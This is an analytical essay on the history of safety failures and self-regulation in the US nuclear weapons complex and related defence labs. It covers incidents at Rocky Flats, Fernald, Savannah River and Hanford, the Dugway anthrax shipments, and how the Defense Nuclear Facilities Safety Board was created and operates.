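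People living nearby inhaled plutonium from the 1957 fire, from routine operations and from an outdoor drum storage area, according to RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project*, an account of a study for Colorado's health department. The drums contaminated the surroundings more than either fire did. They held waste oil containing plutonium, which leaked into the ground. Workers disturbed the soil when they removed the drums, and the wind carried it away. *Historical Public Exposures Studies on Rocky Flats*, a technical report from the same project, dates the plant's highest airborne releases to 1968 and 1969.

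The 1969 fire mattered mainly because it could have been much worse. Len Ackland, a journalism professor who wrote a history of the plant, told High Country News that the fire almost burned through the roof, which would have caused "a Chernobyl-type disaster". The comparison is debatable, since Rocky Flats had no reactor and therefore none of the radioactive iodine that did much of the harm at Chernobyl. But a large plutonium fire in the open air, upwind of a big city, would still have been very bad.

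Two decades later, the plant still had trouble with basic safety precautions. In September 1988, a DOE inspector and two employees walked into an unmarked room where workers were cleaning contaminated equipment, and received small doses of plutonium radiation. The next month, DOE closed the building, which was central to plutonium reprocessing.

In June 1989 FBI agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant that another federal agency owned and was supposed to be regulating. Plutonium operations stopped that November. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

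### Uranium dust at Fernald

The Feed Materials Production Center at Fernald, Ohio, turned uranium into metal for the weapons reactors. It began operating in 1951, and uranium dust escaped through its filters and chimneys for decades. Neighbours did not begin to learn how much had escaped until a filter failed in late 1984.

It is still hard to say exactly how much the Ohio plant released. DOE estimated 395,000 to 555,000 pounds between 1951 and 1985. *DOE Estimate of Ohio A-Plant Emissions Called Low* (Peterson, 1989), in the Washington Post, reported that a private analysis of engineering documents and soil samples put the figure as high as 3.1 million pounds of uranium and other radioactive material. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, from a later review, refers to "thousands of kilograms" of uranium a year going into the river and the air. DOE's range averages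 about 5,000 to 7,500 kilograms a year and the private estimate about 40,000, so the Academies' wording fits DOE's figures better.

The federal study of the site, *Radiation Doses and Risk to Residents from FMPC Operations from 1951-1988* (Killough, Case and colleagues, 1998), had to reconstruct releases that nobody had measured at the time. It covered dust collectors, scrubbers, accidents and unmonitored sources, and estimated how much uranium had reached wells south of the plant. The largest radiation doses were to the lungs and came mainly from radon, a radioactive gas that leaked from the waste silos, although the dust had caused most of the outcry.

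### Near misses at Savannah River

The reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the power of nuclear warheads. The chemical company Du Pont ran them for the government from the early 1950s. In 1985 a Du Pont supervisor, G. C. Ridgely, wrote a memo listing the 30 most significant reactor incidents since 1957. Senator John Glenn and Representative Mike Synar released the memo in the autumn of 1988.

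Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* described some of the incidents that emerged that autumn. In 1960, operators restarting a reactor let its power rise more than 12 times faster than was considered safe. In 1965, a foreman tried to stop a leak by shutting off the reactor's cooling water, which could have caused an explosion, but a senior supervisor stepped in. "One trained man stood between us and disaster," a Du Pont engineer wrote. In 1970, two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Ridgely blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations".

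The 1960 incident stayed out of public view for 28 years. Du Pont's chairman complained that his company was getting "a bum rap", because it had reported the mishaps to the government's regional offices. He may well have been right, but the news often went no further. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the AEC for most of the 1960s, could not recall hearing about many of the incidents. So secrecy seems to have kept much of the record from both the public and the head of the agency that was supposed to regulate the plants.

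Another incident that August showed how far the military reactors had fallen behind civilian ones. Du Pont was restarting the P-Reactor after a four-month shutdown for earthquake repairs. Before a restart, an engineer predicts where the control rods will be when the reactor can sustain a chain reaction, and this prediction was badly wrong. The operators noticed and told their supervisor, but continued the restart. Eventually the reactor could no longer hold its power, and they had to shut it down.

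The engineer had forgotten that tritium in the reactor had been decaying for four months into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. He had also left three control rods out of the calculation. According to GAO's testimony to Congress, *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (Peach 1988), the resulting error was nearly three times the size that would force a commercial reactor to shut down if nobody could explain it. Savannah River's procedures did not cover such errors.

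DOE approved another restart the same day, based on Du Pont's explanation. The head of DOE's local safety branch told GAO that his staff lacked the expertise to check that explanation. The chairman of DOE's new advisory committee of outside experts on nuclear safety learned of the incident a week later from a newspaper reporter.

Press reports that the reactor had been "out of control" were wrong. Peach told Congress that neither the failed start nor a small power increase during the second attempt had endangered anyone. The worry was how the same staff would respond to a dangerous situation they did not understand. The reactor shut down again on 17 August, and by the end of the year the Savannah River Site had no reactors running.

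### How the record came out

The first big breach in the exemption was a lawsuit over mercury. Documents made public in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of the metal. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF), an environmental group, sued DOE for breaking federal hazardous waste and clean water laws. DOE replied that the Atomic Energy Act put it in charge of its own waste and exempted it from state regulation.

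In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, Judge Robert Taylor ruled that the hazardous waste law did apply to Y-12. He waived damages because of the plant's defence mission and because DOE had promised to clean up. The ruling still let the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulate hazardous waste in the weapons complex. Congress expanded their role in 1986 by making clear that federal sites could go on the national list of the most contaminated places. DOE continued to regulate its own nuclear safety.

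The Hanford Education Action League, a citizens' group in Spokane, Washington, combed through thousands of pages of Hanford records that DOE began to make public in 1986. Karen Dorn Steele, a local journalist, reported on the Green Run and the routine releases, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Environmental Studies*. The Washington Post later covered a Senate staff study of further Hanford releases in the early 1950s, some of which had reached Spokane, 115 miles away. The AEC had judged at the time of these releases that "nothing was to be gained by informing the public".

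DOE's leaders deserve some credit for the disclosures. John Herrington, who became Secretary of Energy in 1985, ordered a review of the department's safety work. The review called that work "a disgrace", and Herrington set up a new safety office in response. DOE began releasing the Hanford papers under him, shortly before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986.

Chernobyl made the weapons reactors much harder to defend, especially the N-Reactor. Like the Chernobyl reactor, it used graphite to control its chain reaction and lacked a containment building. Herrington brought in six outside specialists to examine the N-Reactor. They found faulty equipment and "widespread complacency" about safety, and the reactor shut down in January 1987.

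He also asked the National Academies to review all the large weapons reactors. Their October 1987 report found that the reactors did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability but suffered from "acute aging", with suspected cracks at Savannah River. There was a backlog of about 200 incidents that nobody had fully explained. The panel described the complex as "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors", meaning that DOE had passed much of its self-regulation to the companies it was supposed to regulate.

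Academies reports in 1988 and 1989 covered the rest of the complex. They found plutonium in exhaust ducts at Hanford and Rocky Flats. They also found weaknesses in fire protection, 20 years after the second Rocky Flats fire. According to the 1989 report, nearly every facility had contaminated its own site, and many had contaminated land beyond it.

A lot of evidence emerged in these five years, most of it from people outside the chain of command or from insiders whose memos reached Congress. Congress voted to create the Board in 1988, while the scandal was still growing.

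### The bill

In 1988 GAO estimated that it would cost $15 billion to $25 billion to make the production plants safe to operate, and at least $100 billion to modernise the whole complex and clean it up. That was far too low. By the early 2020s, after three decades of cleanup, DOE reported in its accounts that the remaining work would cost more than $500 billion. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because of inflation and because they cover different work, but the expected cost of finishing has risen despite what DOE has already spent.

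Congress created a separate compensation programme for workers in 2000. It pays $150,000 to workers with certain cancers and other illnesses, or to their survivors, and also covers medical costs and some other losses. By 2023 it had paid out more than $20 billion. That total is not a precise measure of harm, because the programme can presume that the job caused a worker's cancer where a site's radiation records are too poor to work out workers' doses.

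Decades of putting production ahead of safety eventually halted production, which also created a military problem. When the Board started work in 1989, all the major production facilities were shut for safety reasons. Warheads need regular refills of tritium, which decays by half in about 12 years, and in 1988 Pentagon sources were warning of a critical shortage by the following summer.

### Which harms are measured and which are disputed

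The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) claims that workers, nearby communities and the environment all "suffered serious harm" while the plants had no independent oversight. The evidence is strongest for the environment, where anyone can test the soil and water, though the remaining danger varies a lot. According to the Department of Energy, Colorado regulators who reviewed soil samples taken in 2019 concluded that the plutonium left around Rocky Flats poses "a small risk, well within regulatory limits".

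The evidence on neighbours' health is much less clear. CDC's *Fernald Dosimetry Reconstruction Project* estimates that radiation from the Fernald plant may have increased lung cancer deaths within 10 kilometres by 1 to 12 percent from 1951 to 1988. The estimate comes from calculated doses and risks rather than a count of extra deaths, and an increase near 1 percent would be almost impossible to detect by counting.

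At Hanford, researchers did look for the illness directly. They identified 5,199 people who might have been exposed as young children, and doctors examined the thyroids of those who took part. CDC (2002) reported that people with higher estimated doses had about as much thyroid disease as people with lower ones, and that the same was true of thyroid cancer, benign lumps and underactive thyroids.

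Many residents did not believe it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Errors Found in Hanford Thyroid Disease Study* reported critics' complaints that the researchers had exaggerated the study's ability to detect an effect and had not properly accounted for fallout from Nevada bomb tests. ATSDR, another federal health agency, decided that the data were too limited for a definitive conclusion about past exposures at Hanford.

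The critics are right that the study leaves some uncertainty, but it is still good evidence against a large effect. CDC's *HTDS Guide* concedes that the findings "do not prove that Hanford radiation had no effect" and says that any effect was probably too small for the best available methods to detect. Iodine-131 can be dangerous. Thyroid cancer rose sharply among children exposed to it after Chernobyl, though they received higher doses and were also exposed to other radiation.

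Secrecy is part of the reason nobody can settle the question. A child's dose depended heavily on how much milk the child drank and which cows it came from. Hanford officials could have asked families about this in the 1950s, when scientists understood the risk from milk. Instead, researchers had to ask some forty years later.

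## Why self-regulation failed, and where it did not

Somebody inside the weapons complex usually knew about its safety problems. For example, a 1966 study called the Trumble report urged major safety reforms, but officials kept it secret for 21 years. Such knowledge seldom led anyone to fix the problems. Investigators in the 1980s and early 1990s documented six reasons for this, most of which made the others worse.

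### Production came first

DOE had to deliver nuclear materials on a schedule that the president set each year. A missed delivery was obvious within months, but a worn valve might not fail for years.

Four reactors at Savannah River ran between 1979 and 1986 at power levels "substantially higher" than their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident, according to a Senate report that Offenhauer quotes. DOE began to lower the power only in late 1986, under pressure from the National Academies and a Senate committee.

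Bigger budgets didn't help much. President Reagan's 1985 budget doubled spending on the weapons programme, but the money came with higher production targets. A Board employee later recalled that the plants concentrated on their product in those years and "deferred other things: maintenance and upgrades and scrap processing".

DOE had safety staff, but they competed with production for the same budget. GAO issued 21 reports on the complex between 1979 and 1987, and repeatedly warned that safety was losing out to production. The review that Secretary Herrington ordered in 1985 found that people saw the safety offices as having "no clout" and that senior managers ignored them "unless a crisis develops".

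### Secrecy kept critics away

Secrecy meant that few people outside the complex could spot a problem or embarrass anyone into fixing it. Even Congress saw little. Until 1977 a single joint committee, which could meet in secret, handled all nuclear matters. It was supposed to oversee the nuclear program, but it also promoted commercial nuclear power.

DOE and its predecessors also paid for nearly all the research on whether radiation was harming their workers. According to a 1989 Senate committee report, DOE's fear of lawsuits had significantly inhibited that research. So secrecy protected the department from liability in addition to keeping information from spies.

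Safety information can be useful without being public. After Three Mile Island, the commercial nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the lessons with other operators, usually without publishing its findings or naming the plant. Its inspectors are competent people from outside the plant, and the weapons complex had very few such inspectors.

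### Contractors had little to lose

DOE's contractors were exempt from regulation by both the NRC and the federal workplace safety agency, as GAO's *Better Oversight Needed for Safety and Health Activities at DOE's Nuclear Facilities* pointed out in 1981. The government also indemnified them, so taxpayers would pay most of the damages if an accident harmed the public. Until 1988, DOE had no power to fine these contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules.

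Representative Ron Wyden complained in 1987 that contractors' fees "often reward higher weapons production over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. A contractor paid this way loses money by stopping for repairs and risks little by carrying on. Wyden was promoting a bill to create an outside overseer, so he had reason to put it strongly. But Admiral James Watkins, who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, similarly summed up his own department's old way of doing business as "trust the contractors".

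Indemnity cannot fully explain the failure, because commercial reactor operators had it too. From 1957 the government would pay up to $500 million for damage from an accident at a private reactor, on top of $60 million of private insurance. The difference is that a commercial operator could still lose its licence.

### Headquarters could not argue back

The AEC left most technical work to its laboratories and contractors, while its own officials handled contracts and budgets. DOE inherited this arrangement. When a contractor said a reactor was safe, officials often could not tell whether that was true, as happened after the failed restart at Savannah River in 1988.

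The National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors* concluded in 1987 that DOE relied "almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns", partly because the contractors had much more technical skill and experience than DOE. The committee that wrote the report included specialists in commercial and naval reactors.

Civil service rules made it hard for DOE to hire good nuclear engineers, but they are only a partial excuse. Congress had exempted the AEC from many of those rules, and it still didn't build a strong technical staff. Its managers seem to have thought they did not need one.

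### No outside standard

Congress gave DOE "nearly complete discretion" over how to protect the public, in the words of the National Academies. Without an outside standard, safety depended on the judgement of experienced people. That can work well while they remain, but inspectors have no standard to check their judgement against, and much of it is lost when they retire.

Around 1991 the contractor at Rocky Flats tried to find out what standards its plutonium buildings had been designed to meet. It searched government archives and interviewed retired staff. The records were reasonable for the two buildings built since 1970 but weak for the seven older ones, including those where the big fires had broken out. Nobody could reliably say whether the older buildings still met their original design, let alone a modern one.

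DOE could borrow the NRC's standards, and sometimes did. But its own reviewers found in 1981 that headquarters had not updated its instructions when the NRC revised its rules after Three Mile Island. In 1986 GAO was still urging DOE to finish the basic safety analyses for its high-hazard facilities.

### The bill came later

Careless waste disposal saved money immediately, and the cost fell on somebody else's budget decades later. For ten years from 1974, a uranium-enrichment plant in Ohio disposed of about 50,000 gallons of contaminated waste oil by ploughing it into the soil. A manager who paid for proper treatment would have had less to spend on production, and would probably have retired before anyone noticed the benefit.

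This may be the hardest of the six causes to fix from inside, because it can operate even when everyone in the organisation is honest and competent, as long as they care more about this year's budget than about the budget in 2020.

### The Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the Navy and DOE, designs the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. It regulates itself, and neither the NRC nor the Board has authority over it. Self-regulation did not fail there, even though the programme began in the same AEC as the weapons complex, used the same physics and kept many of the same secrets.

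In about 1979, Naval Reactors reported more than 1,800 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of operation at sea without a reactor accident. It has reported no reactor accidents since. These are the programme's own claims, and its staff still compile its safety reports, most recently Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*.

Better evidence comes from GAO (1991), which investigated complaints of unsafe conditions at the programme's laboratories and land-based training reactors but did not examine the ships. GAO's staff invited more than 4,000 workers to come forward, offering to hear from them at weekends and after hours. They also reviewed over 1,700 incident reports and found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. They found no evidence that any worker had exceeded the federal radiation limit since 1967. After years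 of telling Congress about DOE's failures, GAO testified that it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE".

Naval Reactors differed in several ways, including its technical strength. It employed about 300 engineers to review reactor designs and changes to them. John Crawford, who worked there for ten years before joining the Board, told Congress that the Navy was "never, ever dependent" on contractors such as Westinghouse for technical choices. Crawford was not a neutral witness, but GAO's description of the programme supports his account.

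The programme also looked hard for small faults. Its field offices carried out 919 safety, health and environmental audits in three years. At the Idaho site, inspectors recorded 199 radiological deficiencies in one month, nearly all of them minor. Contractor officials told GAO that they deliberately pursued small problems to avoid big ones. An organisation that punished managers for high counts would soon have recorded fewer faults.

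Responsibility for the reactors has been unusually clear because it rests with a single director, who is both an admiral and a senior DOE official. Admiral Hyman Rickover held the job for more than three decades, and his successors have had eight-year terms, long enough to have to deal with the results of their decisions. Herrington, by contrast, was already DOE's fifth secretary in a little over seven years.

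The job was also easier in some ways. Two laboratories designed a fairly uniform family of small reactors, and the seven training reactors together produced less power than one typical commercial plant. The weapons complex had to manage large reactors, chemical plants, plutonium workshops and explosives.

Finally, naval crews live close to their reactors. In a serious accident at sea, the crew could die and the Navy could lose the ship, so safety is part of the mission. At Hanford, by contrast, radioactive releases could drift over farms for years without slowing production.

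The Navy's programme did less well where the harm was slower. Its sites buried chemical waste in landfills for decades, and by 1991 its Idaho site had identified 68 places that might be contaminated. Some of the worst contamination at its Knolls laboratory in New York came from AEC plutonium research before the programme was involved there, but the programme created the landfills itself. So even a very good self-regulator was more careful about hazards to its own crews than to people living near its landfills decades later.

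The programme supplemented self-regulation with outside review. At its request, outside reviewers examined the design of every training reactor. It modified one after the NRC raised concerns about how much radiation an accident might release. Its Bettis laboratory also checked 360 NRC documents about faults in commercial equipment and found that 30 applied to the programme's reactors. All of this was voluntary, so a less conscientious director could have stopped it.

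### Can other organisations copy it?

Other nuclear programmes adopted some of the Navy's practices. After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the commercial industry adopted Navy-style record-keeping and more detailed operating rules. Watkins, who had been a leader of the nuclear submarine programme, put resident safety inspectors at DOE's main sites and formed "Tiger Teams" to inspect its nuclear facilities.

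Technical staff are harder to recruit. Money and legal authority are not enough if managers don't want engineers who will argue with them. In the mid-1990s Congress raised the number of technical specialists DOE could hire outside normal civil service rules from 200 to 400, but Crawford complained in 1996 that the department had not used this power effectively.

A law can easily give a single chief a long term, but the result depends on who holds the job. The independence that let Rickover insist on high standards would have protected a careless director just as well. There is also no way to make most managers live beside the consequences of their decisions, especially when those consequences take 30 years to appear.

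### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax spores, irradiated them with gamma rays to kill them, and shipped them to laboratories working on defences against biological weapons. In May 2015 a commercial laboratory in Maryland found that some of the spores were still alive.

The number of laboratories involved kept rising. The Pentagon's first review counted 86, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Days later, Sosin (2015), an official from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Congress there were 192 in *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Incident*. The final count in the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) was 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO also reports 194 laboratories, and counts 575 shipments from 2004 through 2015.

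Even 194 may be too low. Dugway had made 86 lots of supposedly dead spores, but only 33 were still in stock for retesting, and 17 of those contained live spores. The concentrations were low. Nobody fell ill, though 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

Much of this resembles the weapons complex. The Army's investigators found that managers had given quality control too few resources, and that each military laboratory used its own methods for killing and testing spores, with no validated standard. They described a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, in which leaders played down mishaps or blamed them on outsiders. The Pentagon's earlier review was less critical of the staff, finding that they seemed to have followed their protocols correctly but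 that the protocols were inadequate, Inside Defense reported.

But Dugway also had a civilian regulator, the CDC, which registered the laboratory to handle anthrax and could withdraw that registration. Inspections came only every two or three years. The laboratory knew about them in advance, prepared extensively, and tended to cut back its work while the inspectors were there. The inspectors looked at written procedures and cleanliness but did not review how the laboratory made its product. This account comes from the Army, which had an interest in spreading the blame, but the CDC did miss the fault for more than a decade.

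The rules also had a gap. A laboratory had to register with the CDC if it held even one live spore, but not if it held only dead ones. Dugway itself issued the "death certificates" that reclassified its spores from live to dead, so it still regulated itself on the most important judgement, even though it was under external regulation.

That judgement was hard because testing part of a batch can miss live spores. Suppose a batch contains ten live spores and a technician tests a twentieth of it. The chance that all ten are in the untested part is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 percent. The Army's investigators noted that only testing the entire batch could prove it was dead, which would leave nothing to ship. They also raised the possibility that damaged spores had repaired themselves after passing the test.

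Dugway is evidence against self-regulation, but also against assuming that any outside regulator is enough. A customer caught the fault by testing the contents of the vial. The CDC's legal powers became useful only afterwards. In August 2015, when Army investigators found anthrax contamination outside Dugway's containment equipment, the CDC suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax and, three days later, for every other dangerous pathogen and toxin on the agency's list.

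### Other explanations

The age of the plants, which defenders of the weapons complex can point to, explains only part of its safety record. Hanford's worst iodine releases came from brand-new facilities, and Rocky Flats had its first major fire only five years after it opened. Other facilities were old. By 1987 the N-Reactor was 24 years old and had a design life of 20. But age was partly a result of the other causes, since managers had put off maintenance and replacement to keep up production.

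Cold War urgency explains more of the failure, since it is the main reason production came first. Some of the risks that officials took in 1944 were defensible. But urgency is not a full explanation. Naval Reactors worked under the same rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the AEC sharply cut Hanford's iodine emissions in the late 1940s, as the arms race was beginning. Urgency also does little to justify ploughing waste oil into a field in the 1970s.

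Civilian standards were also loose in the 1950s, so an outside regulator might well have allowed much of what happened. This is the best defence of self-regulation, and a good reason not to blame it for all of the early damage. Most of Hanford's iodine escaped before there was a commercial nuclear industry to compare Hanford with.

The defence gets much weaker after the 1960s, because the civilian side by then had binding rules that DOE could have copied. The civilian side also improved a great deal after Three Mile Island, while DOE, with the same lessons available, made only scattered changes. In 1986, however, House committees complained that the civilian side had slipped back into the "business-as-usual mentality" of the years before the accident.

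None of the six causes was enough by itself. Naval Reactors had secrecy, and commercial operators had indemnity. A department, whether DOE or the Pentagon, seems most likely to fail at regulating itself when several of these conditions hold at once:

- Managers get credit for output, and the safety staff depend on the same bosses and budget.
- The harm is slow, or falls mainly on people outside the organisation.
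- No competent outsider can test the product or read the incident reports.
- Contractors know far more than the officials supervising them and have little to lose from an accident.
- There is no outside standard that would show when safety is falling behind.
- Leaders move on before the results of their decisions arrive.

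## How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board works

By May 1987 even DOE accepted that a permanent outside body should review its nuclear safety. Congress then spent 16 months arguing about what that body could make the department do.

### The argument in Congress

The bills varied a lot in strength, as Offenhauer describes in her history of the Board. One would have put the weapons plants under the NRC, an option several environmental campaigners favoured. The NRC objected that it lacked the resources, that weapons plants differed technically from power reactors, and that military and civilian nuclear work should stay separate. Another bill, from Representative Norman Dicks, would have created a new agency whose head could set limits on radioactive emissions and suspend work at a plant that did not reasonably protect the public.

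Senator Glenn's bill, which became the basis of the final law, was milder. It proposed a board of three experts who could investigate and make recommendations but not shut anything down. If the Secretary of Energy refused to act on certain recommendations, the president would review the dispute. Glenn wanted this review because the weapons programme had a long record of ignoring its advisers. For example, the N-Reactor lacked containment, although the government's reactor safety committee had called containment "essential" in the late 1950s. Supporters of a strong overseer did not want another powerless body.

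DOE and the Pentagon worried that safety demands could keep the reactors at Savannah River shut. The reactors were in poor shape, but the site was the country's only source of tritium. Opponents of a strong board argued that if the reactors stayed shut, the United States would be "unilaterally disarming".

The Senate Armed Services Committee raised narrower and better objections. Glenn's wording could give a small leak the same standing as a Chernobyl-scale accident. The committee also worried that citizens' groups hostile to nuclear weapons might sue to make the board use its full powers, and that the board might push DOE to patch up obsolete plants with money it needed to replace them.

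Joseph Salgado, DOE's under secretary, argued that publicity could substitute for enforcement, because the Secretary could not quietly ignore advice if he had to answer it publicly by a deadline. Glenn doubted this, since much of what the board and the department discussed would be classified. That is a good objection to relying on publicity in any secret programme.

The law that President Reagan signed on 29 September 1988 was a compromise. It required the Secretary to answer the Board publicly, but kept presidential review only for emergencies. Congress left most of the cleanup of old waste to the environmental regulators. It also told the Board to report after five years on whether it needed enforcement powers, which helped reassure Glenn. He called the result "a scaled-down version of my proposal" and promised to keep trying to strengthen it.

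### Five members and a quorum

The amended law, reprinted in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), requires the Board to have five civilian members who are "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety". The president nominates them and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and none may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with either.

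Members serve staggered five-year terms. An older copy of the law, DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation*, shows that they could originally serve any number of terms and stay on until a successor took office. A 2019 amendment limits members to two terms. It also requires them to leave when a term expires, unless that would leave the Board without a quorum.

The Board needs three members for a quorum. Since 2022, the chair has been able to carry on the Board's work for up to a year after it loses its quorum. To issue a recommendation or open an investigation during that year, the chair must notify Congress, wait 30 days and get another member's agreement. The law does not clearly cover a chair who is the only member.

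### What the Board can see and do

The Board oversees the DOE facilities that produce or use nuclear material for national security, and DOE's nuclear waste storage facilities. It does not oversee Naval Reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives and materials, or waste sites that the NRC licenses. It also has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves. For example, it can review the building where technicians dismantle a warhead, but not the safety of the warhead's design. DOE must still give the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its work.

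DOE must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. The original law required only "ready access". According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress changed the wording in 2019 and added that access does not depend on how hazardous DOE considers a facility. The Secretary can refuse information only to someone who lacks a security clearance or does not need it for their work. If DOE refuses a written request, both DOE and the Board must report the refusal to Congress.

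The contractors that run the sites have a weaker duty to cooperate with the Board, limited to what their contracts require or what they agree to. If they refuse, the Board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a court can punish anyone who defies the subpoena. The Board never used this power in its early years.

The Board can also hold hearings, station its own staff at the sites and order the Secretary to report to it on a subject, which is one of the few things it can compel. It must review the design of every new facility before construction starts. But the law doesn't allow the review to delay construction, so DOE can start building while the Board still objects to the design.

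### How safe is safe enough

The Board's recommendations must aim for "adequate protection of public health and safety". Congress took this standard from commercial nuclear regulation, where it means reasonable assurance that a plant will not endanger the public. The Armed Services Committee rejected zero risk as a goal. It expected weapons plants to be generally as safe as commercial ones, though not always to follow the same detailed rules.

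The Board must also consider whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible. Since 2013 it has had to specifically assess risk when it has enough data. Its first chairman, John Conway, decided at the outset that "the public" included the plants' workers, and Congress added workers to the law in 2019.

The "adequate protection" standard is broad enough that the Board and the Secretary of Energy can easily disagree about what it requires. The Board makes its own judgment, but the Secretary normally makes the final decision, and the law doesn't assign a third party to resolve disputes.

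### From draft to completion

The members vote on whether a problem deserves a formal recommendation. The law then sets a timetable.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Board sends the Secretary a draft | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Secretary comments on the draft, if he or she wishes | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Board publishes the final recommendation | "Promptly" after the Secretary receives it; the public then has 30 days to comment |
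| Secretary publicly accepts or rejects all or part of it | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more if the Board agrees |
| Secretary sends a plan for carrying out whatever he or she accepted | 90 days after publication of the final decision, plus 45 more if the Secretary gives the Board and Congress reasons |
| DOE completes the plan | One year after sending it, or the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress |

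Getting from a draft to a plan can therefore take about five and a half months if everyone meets the deadlines, and more than eight with extensions. The Secretary can start the work sooner. The law sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress.

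After accepting a recommendation, the Secretary can still decide that it is impracticable for budgetary reasons or that it would affect DOE's ability to supply the weapons stockpile. The Secretary must report either decision to the president and the same committees. This clause addresses the fear of unilateral disarmament fairly directly, because it lets the Secretary openly put the stockpile ahead of a safety recommendation.

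For an "imminent or severe threat", the Board skips the draft and sends its recommendation to the president and the Secretary of Energy at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the president, who decides and gives Congress the reasons. This is the only route with no deadline for a decision. The Armed Services Committee's example of such a threat was the excessive power of the Savannah River reactors.

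Classified information stays out of the published versions on every route.

### The Hanford waste tanks

When the Board started work in October 1989, nobody knew whether some of Hanford's old waste tanks might explode. In 1957 a waste tank had exploded at Mayak in the Soviet Union, contaminating several hundred square miles and forcing 11,000 people to leave. Some of Hanford's single-walled tanks contained ferrocyanide, which can explode if it reacts with the nitrates that were also in the waste.

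Three Board members visited Hanford that December. On 27 March 1990 Conway sent Admiral Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, Recommendation 90-3, which contained four pieces of advice on the explosion risk. The process had no draft stage until Congress added one in 2013. Watkins accepted the advice on 10 May, and on 10 August he sent the Board the Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan in Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendations*. Both replies came at about the time the law required.

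The plan evidently did not satisfy the Board. DNFSB's *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (1990), dated 11 October and known as Recommendation 90-7, addressed how DOE proposed to carry out the first recommendation. Its six parts covered temperature measurement, continuous monitoring, waste sampling, chemical experiments and emergency planning.

These requests were simple, but DOE lacked basic facts about the tanks. According to *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue*, a later paper from the site's contractors, little was known in 1990 about what could set off a reaction in the tanks or what the consequences would be. That same October, DOE formally acknowledged that its safety documents did not adequately cover a ferrocyanide accident.

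DOE replied to the new recommendation, 90-7, on 3 December, according to its index of the correspondence, *Hanford Waste Tanks Codes and Standards*. It sent a plan in March 1991. The contractor, Westinghouse Hanford, reported in its *Quarterly report on Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 90-7* that work had begun on everything in the plan by the end of that year. In May 1992 the Board closed the original recommendation, 90-3, because 90-7 had replaced it.

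The law allowed DOE a year to finish the work, but it took much longer. DOE needed until 1995 to put working temperature probes in every ferrocyanide tank and report that the first two parts were complete. In March 1996 it told Conway that it had finished its work on the recommendation (Department of Energy 1996). The Board closed 90-7 on 4 September 1996, five and a half years after receiving the plan, and moved one remaining commitment to a broader recommendation on Hanford's tanks. The closing date comes from a DOE letter. DOE's index gives October 1995, but it also lists progress reports on 90-7 as late as August 1996, so the letter is probably right.

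The ferrocyanide was much less dangerous than people had feared. Over the decades it had broken down into fairly inert compounds that could not sustain an explosive reaction, and the DNFSB agreed to close the issue. Nobody knew in 1990 that the hazard had already gone away. DOE spent years on it and found this out through the kind of sampling and experiments that the Board had asked for.

### Why DOE took the advice

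No Secretary of Energy rejected a recommendation in the Board's first twenty years, though carrying out the recommendations was much harder than accepting them. DOE accepted Recommendation 90-2, on safety standards, but needed 51 months and five versions to produce a plan that the Board considered adequate.

Still, the Board's advice forced DOE to act in ways that earlier advice had not. A federal appeals court held that the Board was "decision-forcing" rather than strictly advisory, since it could investigate thoroughly and make the Secretary take a public position. The Secretary could reject the advice, but only in writing and with reasons that Congress and the newspapers could read.

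The Board's technical expertise also made it hard to dismiss. Its first five members included a former head of reactor regulation at the NRC, an earthquake engineering specialist, and a physicist who had chaired an international nuclear safety group. According to Conway, all five had worked with the AEC or in Admiral Rickover's naval programme. DOE had few people who could convincingly contradict them on a technical question.

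DOE also needed the Board's approval because it wanted to reopen some of its production plants and the public no longer trusted the department's assurances. David Skaggs, the congressman whose district was near Rocky Flats, told the Board that when DOE declared the plant ready, people would ask the Board whether it was really safe. The Board could not legally stop a restart, but DOE would have found it politically difficult to go ahead over the Board's objections.

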